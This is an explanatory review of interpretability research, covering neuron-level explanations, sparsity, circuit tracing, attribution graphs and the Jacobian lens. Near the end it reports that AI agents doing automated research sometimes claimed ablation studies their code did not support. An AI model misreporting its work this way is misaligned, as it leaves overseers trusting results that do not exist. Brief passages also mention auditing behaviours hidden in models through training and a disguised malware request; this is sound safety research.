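*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports measurements to support the essay. Cammarata is a coauthor and works with the others at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

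Tigges and colleagues began with three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be the wrong unit of study:

- Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups of neurons or directions mean anything.
- Each neuron might respond strongly to such varied text that no short description covers it.
- Descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron is active, and how strongly.

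Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero on each pass through the model raised the loss by 2.9%.

If the normal loss were 2.00, that would raise it to about 2.06, and the model's typical probability for the correct next token would fall slightly, from 13.5% to 12.8%. But the loss is an average, so the same rise could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from a few severe failures. If the whole rise fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would go up by 5.8, and the model would give the correct token about one three-hundredth of its former probability. The ablation also shows only which activations the model relies on, not whether anyone can interpret them.

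To study what the neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate each one and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped each neuron's activity into "modes" with similar causes and effects. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important activity has a few functions that a short description can cover.

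The researchers had AI agents run experiments on the neurons and write the descriptions, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a language model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random. Random passages contain few near misses such as "2001", so the description "2000 and 2001" could get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to "2000". Rarity is also a problem, as it was for the French neuron. If a neuron is active in only one passage in 1,000 and the language model is wrong 5% of the time, most of the passages it flags won't activate the neuron.

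The simulation test was more demanding. The researchers switched a neuron off, put in the activations that the description predicted, and measured how much of the resulting increase in loss this reversed. The predictions reversed 73% of what an ideal simulation could. For example, if switching the neuron off raised the loss by 100 units and an ideal simulation could undo 80 of them, the description would undo about 58. Unlike a correlation with the neuron's activations, this test ties the description to what the model computes with the neuron. But it covers only strong activations, and it doesn't show what happens when simulations replace many neurons at once and their errors add up.

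Finally, the researchers used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description fitted loosely to old examples would be unlikely to lead to such text. However, like other tests on text written to fit a description, this one can't show that a description is too narrow. Detection and simulation are better at showing this because they also use text that activates the neuron for other reasons.

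All of these results depend on the text used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum post that praises the work, asks for tests on stranger material, including gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and made-up patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. Such tests matter because safety researchers care most about behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post also suggests comparing an explanation with what anyone could guess from reading the prompt, such as that the model will use a Colorado neuron when the prompt is about Colorado.

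### What critics said

The essay drew strong praise and quick replies. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises the reaction, drawing on *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford, who has argued that interpretability researchers should be as ambitious as biologists, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public false hopes about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

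All three replied before the companion paper appeared, so Potts's complaint about a hunch is weaker now. Hilton's objection doesn't depend on the measurements in the same way. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable because they measure different things. Someone could know the main job of nine in ten neurons and still be unable to explain a behaviour, because an explanation also has to show how the neurons work together.

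Those connections may be messy even if the neurons are clean. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects networks to compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that it is needed much more in the stream. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 neurons all read from and write to a stream of 768 numbers. On this view, Cammarata is right about neurons, but superposition still exists in the stream.

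A narrow stream makes the connections between neurons harder to interpret. One neuron's direct effect on another depends on how closely the direction the first writes to matches the direction the second reads from. When thousands of neurons share a few hundred dimensions, many unrelated pairs will match a little by chance. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) use the term "interference weights" for connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They point out that such weights would exist even if researchers had a perfect set of features. When these weights are large, two parts of the model can appear to work together even though they are never active at the same time. The paper, from August, still treats neurons as polysemantic.

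Outside tests matter more than usual here because Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

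The same month brought related tests from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as at what activates them. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation:

what the neuron adds = activation × a fixed vector

The vector stays the same whatever the prompt, so a neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still have the same effect each time. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both when the model names the author of the fourth Gospel and when it names the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The texts share only the answer, "John", and the neuron pushes the model towards it in both cases. An existing automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

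Shone and Dunlap used this approach to test three objections to studying neurons. The first is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The second is that a concept's representation seems to change from layer to layer, as others had found. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. The third is that a model spreads each fact over many neurons. They agree that a researcher usually has to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but found that those neurons generally represent related concepts.

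The 1% figure covers only cases where a neuron adds two concepts in the same contribution. It leaves out neurons that add one concept on one text and an unrelated concept on another, which a neuron can do by being positive on the first and negative on the second. The figure therefore supports Cammarata's practice of counting poles separately, but it doesn't show that 99% of neurons add only one concept. It also relies on the J-lens, a tool for interpreting these vectors, to identify what a neuron contributes.

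In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text and steering models. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE units also did worse than a simple probe on a similar task, although neurons need no dictionary. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

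They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training. They helped explain how several methods make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and most of these methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it from the network. These uses don't require every neuron to be clean. For example, an auditor can investigate one neuron that changed during the extra training without understanding the other million.

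### More neurons, smaller share

The sparsity result in the Goodfire paper comes from one model, so it can't show whether neurons become easier or harder to study as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured sparsity in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, the group kept the strongest neurons in every layer on each token, set the rest to zero, and found the smallest share it could keep without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

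In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons:

- smallest model: 37.9% of about 37,000 neurons = about 14,000 per token
- largest model: 21.5% of about 1.33 million neurons = about 286,000 per token

The share fell and the number rose in all four families of dense models, which are models without experts:

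| Family | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons on each token, and in every family the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the model. That gives some reason for optimism, but a person who wants to follow a prediction still has to read the neurons one by one. For a single token, at one minute per neuron, reading 14,000 neurons would take about six working weeks, and reading 286,000 would take more than two working years.

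The sceptic's figure is more relevant for a full account of a model, but it overstates the work needed for most purposes. The test requires the model to keep nearly all of its accuracy on all kinds of text, while a single behaviour may need far fewer neurons. Researchers can also describe a neuron once and reuse the description on every later token, but they need a new account of how several hundred thousand active neurons combined to produce each word.

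inneratom-ai also recalculated Goodfire's own figure. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen, which is 7.8%. But each layer also has a shared expert that is always on, and the test left it untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share to about 18%, which implies that there are around 512 of them: (320 + 512) ÷ (4,096 + 512) = 18%. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. The model is therefore still sparse, but less so than 7.8% suggests.

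Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router. If it sends mostly tokens about cooking to one expert, the neurons there will seem to respond mainly to cooking, even if they would respond to many other things. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself, and says the result might not hold there.

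This evidence deserves some caution because it comes from a little-known group's first post on the forum LessWrong, and other researchers have not yet repeated the measurements. Despite the post's title, the group also tested sparsity rather than meaning. The group says it will test Cammarata's 90% figure next.

An older study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), did test meaning, though in image models. It collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people about 767 units in nine networks. Each participant saw nine images that produced high activation in a unit and nine that produced low activation, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

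People were right about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were real photographs. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. People did no better with larger networks or larger training sets, and they did slightly worse with the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than with InceptionV1. Artificial images made by feature visualisation were less helpful than photographs for every network, which fits Cammarata's complaint about the old tools.

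The 80% came from an easy version of the task, in which the new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder by using images from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with artificial examples it fell almost to chance. Tigges and colleagues likewise could describe neurons most precisely when activations were strong. They argue that focusing on strong activations doesn't leave out too much, because the model they studied depends mostly on them.

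The two views of ConvNeXt are harder to reconcile. 高 reports that Cammarata's team could read more than 99% of the neurons in its last layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues found its units no easier to interpret than those of a network from 2014. The difference may be partly because Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from many layers. They also relied on ordinary people who saw a few example images, whereas Cammarata's team used better visualisations and automated experiments. Zimmermann and colleagues had considered whether the networks were already interpretable and researchers lacked the right method, but they thought their own methods were the best available at the time.

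Their task could settle the disagreement if researchers gave new participants Cammarata's descriptions instead of example images, included some descriptions of random directions, and asked them to choose between images of middling activation. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing every neuron in Qwen3-32B would cost almost $6 million, but a random sample of a few hundred would be enough to check a claim of 90%.

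## Tracing circuits in larger models

With a description of every neuron, researchers would still have to trace circuits, which they have done mostly in models about the size of GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small.

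### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues gave Chinchilla multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. To answer one, a model has to identify the right option and then output its letter. They studied only how the model finds the letter, which smaller models couldn't do. A version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, while the full model did so 68% of the time.

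Because the residual stream is a sum, the team could calculate from a single run how much each component directly added to the logit of the right letter. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, but 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs on a question with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer.

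The most interesting of these were the "correct letter" heads, which copy the label of the right option to the output. A head selects which tokens to draw on by comparing a list of numbers at the current token, called a query, with a list at each earlier token, called a key. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could compress each list to three numbers without harming the heads' performance. They guessed that the three numbers represented an item's position in a sequence, such as "second item".

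They tested this guess by changing the questions. Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads kept only a third to a half of their effect. The heads therefore seem to respond partly to an option's position and partly to the particular letters. Chinchilla itself did badly with the labels 1 to 4, so that test provides little evidence for or against the explanation.

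Activation patching and the other standard tools therefore worked on a large model, but the researchers' account of what the heads compute was only partly right. They learned this by testing it on inputs unlike those they had used to develop it. Even the successful part covers only the last steps of one skill, on six topics that Chinchilla was good at. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers could not satisfactorily explain why.

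### How to build an attribution graph

In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team presented a more automated approach. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described how to make an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led a model to output one particular token. They build it in six steps:

1. Train a sparse stand-in for the model's MLPs.
2. Run the original model on a prompt and freeze its attention, so that each head keeps drawing on the same tokens in the same proportions.
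3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the output.
4. Prune the features and connections that have little influence on the output.
5. Group features that play similar roles.
6. Change some of these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The stand-in is called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs an activation, a transcoder imitates an MLP's computation by predicting the MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graph, because one feature can replace a chain of similar features that pass the same information from layer to layer.

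On its own, the stand-in is a rough copy. The best one for a small 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, and the team had left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. So for each prompt, the researchers add back whatever the stand-in missed, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The output then matches the original exactly, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the graph is right.

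Freezing the attention, along with a rescaling step, makes the effects between features simple to add up:

input to a feature = sum of (activity of each earlier feature × weight of its connection) + inputs from the prompt's tokens and from error nodes

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a total input of 4. A Texas feature with an activity of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 supplies 4 × 0.5 = 2. A feature for naming capitals, with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4, supplies 1.2, and error nodes supply the remaining 0.8. The Texas feature therefore accounts for half of the input, and the fifth that comes from error nodes is unexplained.

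Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group them by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, with a stand-in of 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The simplified graph contains both routes:

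- Dallas → Texas → say "Austin"
- capital → say a capital → say "Austin"
- Dallas → "Austin" directly

The researchers then changed the feature groups in Claude itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | the Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | the model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | the model answers "Sacramento" |

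The California features came from the graph for a similar prompt about Oakland. This swap is the most convincing of the three tests, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin" but few would make it output "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues had also labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effects.

The tests were still coarse. The team changed whole groups of features at once, pushed them to negative values instead of switching them off, and kept attention frozen. Ameisen and colleagues add that they usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. In a more systematic check, they ablated single features and compared the effects on later features with those predicted from the graphs, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers, so longer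 chains in a graph are less reliable than single links.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the insight themselves, so the share might be lower for prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. They also say their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, even in the successful cases.

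Error nodes are one reason, because errors accumulate along a path. If 80% of the input at each step comes from known sources, only 64% of the influence over two steps does. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs for the 18-layer model, known sources supplied about 80% of the inputs, weighted by importance, but the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt. Unusual text is even harder to trace. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

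The errors were also larger in the larger model:

| Model | Features in the stand-in | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Claude's stand-in had three times as many features as the other model's and used more of them on each token, but its error was almost twice as large. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show the same pattern.

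Frozen attention causes a different problem. When Claude was asked in what year the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945, the graph showed only that information had come from the text next to that option. It didn't show why the heads had attended to B instead of A or C, which Lieberum and colleagues had investigated in Chinchilla. Ameisen and colleagues say that this gap makes many graphs "essentially useless". Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention using pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to.

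### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit made of the model's own neurons needs no stand-in and has no reconstruction errors. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from Stanford and the research lab Transluce, argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons set SAE features against an MLP's output to the stream, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves instead, the circuits were about a hundred times smaller.

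They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, with a grammar task. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and some sentences put other nouns in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two different words as two, were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, meaning the model's preference for the right verb was nearly as strong as before. Ablating those 200 instead removed almost all of the preference. SAE circuits needed a similar number of features.

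The ablations covered only neurons and left all the attention heads working. That is a large omission because the task depends on carrying information from a noun to a later verb. A full explanation of the mechanism would have to include the heads. The task is also narrow, with four sentence patterns and 40 held-out sentence pairs for each.

The team also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the same Llama model and found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state. Changing these neurons changed the answer, much as changing features had in Claude. Two different methods therefore found the same intermediate step in two different models.

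Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that transcoder features were easier to interpret than neurons and left less unexplained, even when they counted only strongly active neurons. The two results are compatible because Arora and colleagues measured how few neurons carry a behaviour, not how easily people can interpret each one.

### Architecture or size?

Another recent study questions whether larger models are harder to study at all. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: the Mary and John task, induction (continuing a repeated sequence), and recalling facts. He removed attention heads, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance:

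| Model | Mary and John | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | cannot do it | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to how the heads are built. Besides a query and keys, a head uses values, which hold the information it takes from each token. Each Pythia head computes its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 saves memory by having groups of six or seven heads share them. Most leading deployed models use this or a similar design, so if Venkatesh is right, they may be easier to study than you would expect from their size.

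His evidence is too weak for that conclusion. He acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data, tokens and training methods. He also worded the factual questions differently for each family. A fair test would be to train matched models with and without shared values.

The counts may not be comparable either, because removing one set of shared values disables every head that uses it. If each of the six removals in the largest Qwen model disabled a different group of seven heads, they disabled 42 in all, more than the 28 in the largest Pythia.

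A small number of critical heads can also result from general damage to the model. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for both names and facts were in layer 0, the first layer. All later layers build on its output, so removing those heads could disrupt many tasks. Venkatesh found that removing heads in other layers did little harm, which suggests that layer 0 is unusually important but not that its role is specific to these tasks. He could check by removing the same heads and measuring the model's loss on ordinary text.

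He also gives inconsistent numbers for one of his main findings, a sudden change in how Qwen models recall facts. He says the smallest model needs eight removals and the two larger ones need one, but his results table and another sentence in the same section give one removal for all three.

Within each family, the number of removals seems to change with model size, though not always in the same direction. Induction took more removals in larger models, rising from 22 to 28 in Pythia and from 2 to 6 in Qwen2.5. For facts, the Pythia counts fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as the models got larger when Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, but not when he used only the facts that all three models knew.

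### Four meanings of scale

People who ask whether circuit tracing scales may be asking how much compute it needs, how much human labour it takes, how much of a model's behaviour it covers, or how long a behaviour it can explain. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The compute required is the least worrying problem at present. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a stand-in for a Gemma model with 2 billion weights takes about 210 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and that training one for a model with 9 billion takes about 3,800 hours. That is 18 times the compute for a model 4.5 times as large, partly because they assumed more features and more training data. But researchers train the stand-in only once and can then make many graphs with it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that makes these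 graphs for popular open models. Neuron circuits don't require this training, and the method that Arora and colleagues used to rank neurons needs only one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for the older method they tested.

Human labour is a bigger obstacle. Lieberum and colleagues called their work labour-intensive and wanted more of it automated. Attribution graphs automate the search for connections, but people still have to label the features, group them and decide what to test. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked in every case. Each prompt also needs a new graph, and the work done on one may not carry over to the next. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

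Coverage is harder to judge, because researchers mostly report the behaviours they managed to explain. A capital city, a verb ending and a multiple-choice letter are all small, well-defined outputs. Explaining them in a large model shows that the method can work at that size, but not what share of the model's everyday behaviour researchers could explain with the same effort.

### More than one token

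The length of a behaviour matters because most circuit methods explain a single token. They trace one number back through the network, such as the logit of "Austin" or the difference between the logits of "are" and "is", and a long answer has no such number. Each token the model generates also becomes part of the input for the next, so a 1,000-token answer comes from 1,000 separate runs on a growing text. A researcher could make a graph for every run, but would still have to work out how the graphs fit together.

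A graph for one token can reveal computation that began several tokens earlier. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Claude had therefore planned the ending before it wrote the line. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because the stand-in model missed some of the plans.

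Other researchers trace how pieces of text influence each other over a long answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that links each generated token to the prompt and to everything the model wrote before it. Suppose a model calculates a bill. Its final answer depends 80% on a line of working and 20% directly on the price in the prompt, and the line of working depends equally on the price and the quantity:

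- influence of the price = 20% + (80% × 50%) = 60%
- influence of the quantity = 80% × 50% = 40%

Someone who looked only at direct links to the prompt would conclude that the quantity didn't matter. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* describes a method that analyses a whole span of words at once and cuts computing time from hours to seconds. These methods help show which text an answer came from, but not which features or heads turned that text into the answer.

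### An agent that invents buttons

Length is an even greater problem with agents, which take many actions and receive new information after each one. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent on live websites, where it sometimes tried to use parts of a page that didn't exist. At each step, it had to choose from a list of the actions available on the page. When asked to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list. It invented about a third of its 2,071 actions in this way.

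The researchers could predict and prevent many of these failures. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, scored an invented action higher than a valid one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Steering the model along the direction of a similar probe, just as it began to name a page element, corrected up to 85% of invented actions but spoiled 7% of valid ones. If those rates held for all the agent's actions, the share of invented ones would fall from about 33% to about 10%.

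But when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a data format, the probe became much less accurate and the steering much less effective. The direction had evidently captured something about the format as well as the failure.

They had little success finding the parts of the model responsible for the invented actions. Their best intervention, which strengthened all the heads in one layer and weakened three MLPs, fixed only 8.9% of them. Making a single MLP ten times stronger caused errors, but these were gibberish, whereas the agent's own mistakes were plausible, such as a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". An SAE trained on ordinary text didn't help either, because the features that best separated invented actions from valid ones seemed unrelated to the failure.

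Activation patching was difficult because it needs two inputs that differ in one known way, and two steps of a web agent usually differ in the page, the task and the history. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matching pairs by deleting the agent's chosen valid action, but the agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases. Even when it did, the two runs went on to different pages and could no longer be compared. The source of a decision also varied, because in about half of the valid steps the agent had used the same page element before and could find it in its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

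This is one kind of failure in one fairly small model. The researchers mostly intervened on whole heads and MLPs, so they could have missed a circuit of a few hundred neurons, like the one Arora and colleagues found for verbs. An engineer who needed a more reliable agent could still use the probe and the steering now, as long as she rechecked them whenever the prompt format changed. But she would not know why the agent invents buttons, so she could not predict which other changes would make the fix stop working.

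## Automated explanation and models trained to be explainable

Researchers can reduce the human labour that explanations take by giving the work to AI systems or by training models whose parts are easier to explain.

### Agents that run experiments

In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 mostly wrote its descriptions from examples that researchers had already collected. An agent can also run code, so it can design an experiment and respond to the result. Asked to explain a neuron, it might proceed like this:

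1. It reads the texts that activate the neuron most and guesses "the years 2000 and 2001".
2. It writes sentences that contain "2001" and runs them through the model.
3. The neuron stays inactive, so the agent changes the description to "the year 2000".
4. It tries "2000 people" and "$2000" to see whether the neuron responds to the year or just the number.
5. It switches the neuron off and looks at which predictions get worse.

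Goodfire's neuron descriptions came from agents that ran experiments. Agents can save time and also improve the tests, because they can deliberately write near misses such as "2001".

Someone still has to check that an agent did what it reports. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents MechEvalAgent, a system that checks whether the research followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether the findings extend to new cases. Agents sometimes claimed ablation studies that the code didn't support. Anyone who read only the report would have taken those claims as causal evidence.

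The speaker thinks automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, but says they don't yet have the tools to evaluate the automated evaluators. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* is more optimistic about automating interpretability, though its argument also depends on computers being able to verify progress. Computers can easily check whether a description predicts a neuron's activations, but checking whether an explanation is faithful is much harder because researchers don't agree on a test for faithfulness.

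### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, can give an agent or a person a first hypothesis. It turns an activation from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), an introduction for general readers, compares what the lens reveals to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and deliberately use.

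An older method, the logit lens, converts the residual stream at a given layer directly into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers represent information in a different form, so the results are often unreadable. The J-lens translates the stream into the form it would have at the final layer before converting it into scores.

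To make the translation, researchers calculate how a tiny change to each number in the stream at one layer would affect each number in the final stream, at the same token and at later ones. The grid of these effects is a Jacobian. It differs from prompt to prompt, so they average it over a thousand prompts:

J = average of (change in the final stream ÷ small change in the stream at this layer)

word scores = W × rescaled (J × activation)

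W is the matrix that the model itself uses to convert its final stream into scores for each token.

The lens averages a direction's effects across prompts, so effects that change sign from prompt to prompt can cancel out. Suppose that a small push in one direction raises the logit of "France" by 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 on three prompts, and changes the logit of "blue" by 3, −3 and 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the lens links the direction to "France" but not to "blue".

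The technical paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, Claude had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although Claude wrote neither. On other prompts, the lens showed that Claude had noticed a bug in some code or identified what a protein does from its sequence.

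The researchers also tested whether these words had any effect. When they asked Claude to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before Claude named it. They swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, and Claude answered "Rugby". They then split the representations of many concepts into a part made of a few J-lens directions, which held only 6% to 7% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the first part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

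That comparison rules out the possibility that any push of the same size would have worked. But the researchers acknowledge that the method should do well when the task is to name a word, because it selects directions for their effect on words. A harder test is whether the model uses the same directions when it reasons silently. They report that when they suppressed the J-lens directions, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

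The lens can miss a great deal. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. A few J-lens directions never account for more than 10% of the total variation in activations. The lens also shows which concepts are present but not how the model computed them, so researchers would still need to trace a circuit to learn where "nine" came from.

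The J-lens may not work on every model either. In *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, it did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. The J-lens ranked the right answer 11,184th in the first layer tested and put it in the top ten only in the last. This test used at most 150 sequences, and GPT-2 is a far weaker model than Claude, so it doesn't refute the results on Claude. But it is a reason to check the lens on each new model, using questions whose intermediate steps are known.

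Averaging may cause part of the trouble, since some tokens give very noisy estimates. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

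### Models that describe activations

A list of single words leaves a lot to the reader's imagination. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to write whole paragraphs instead. A natural language autoencoder works like an SAE with text in the middle. One model reads an activation and describes it in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the words alone:

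error = |activation − activation rebuilt from the description|²

Both models start as copies of the model under study. They are first trained on Claude's summaries of the text that produced each activation, then trained together to reduce the reconstruction error. After training, they reconstructed 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

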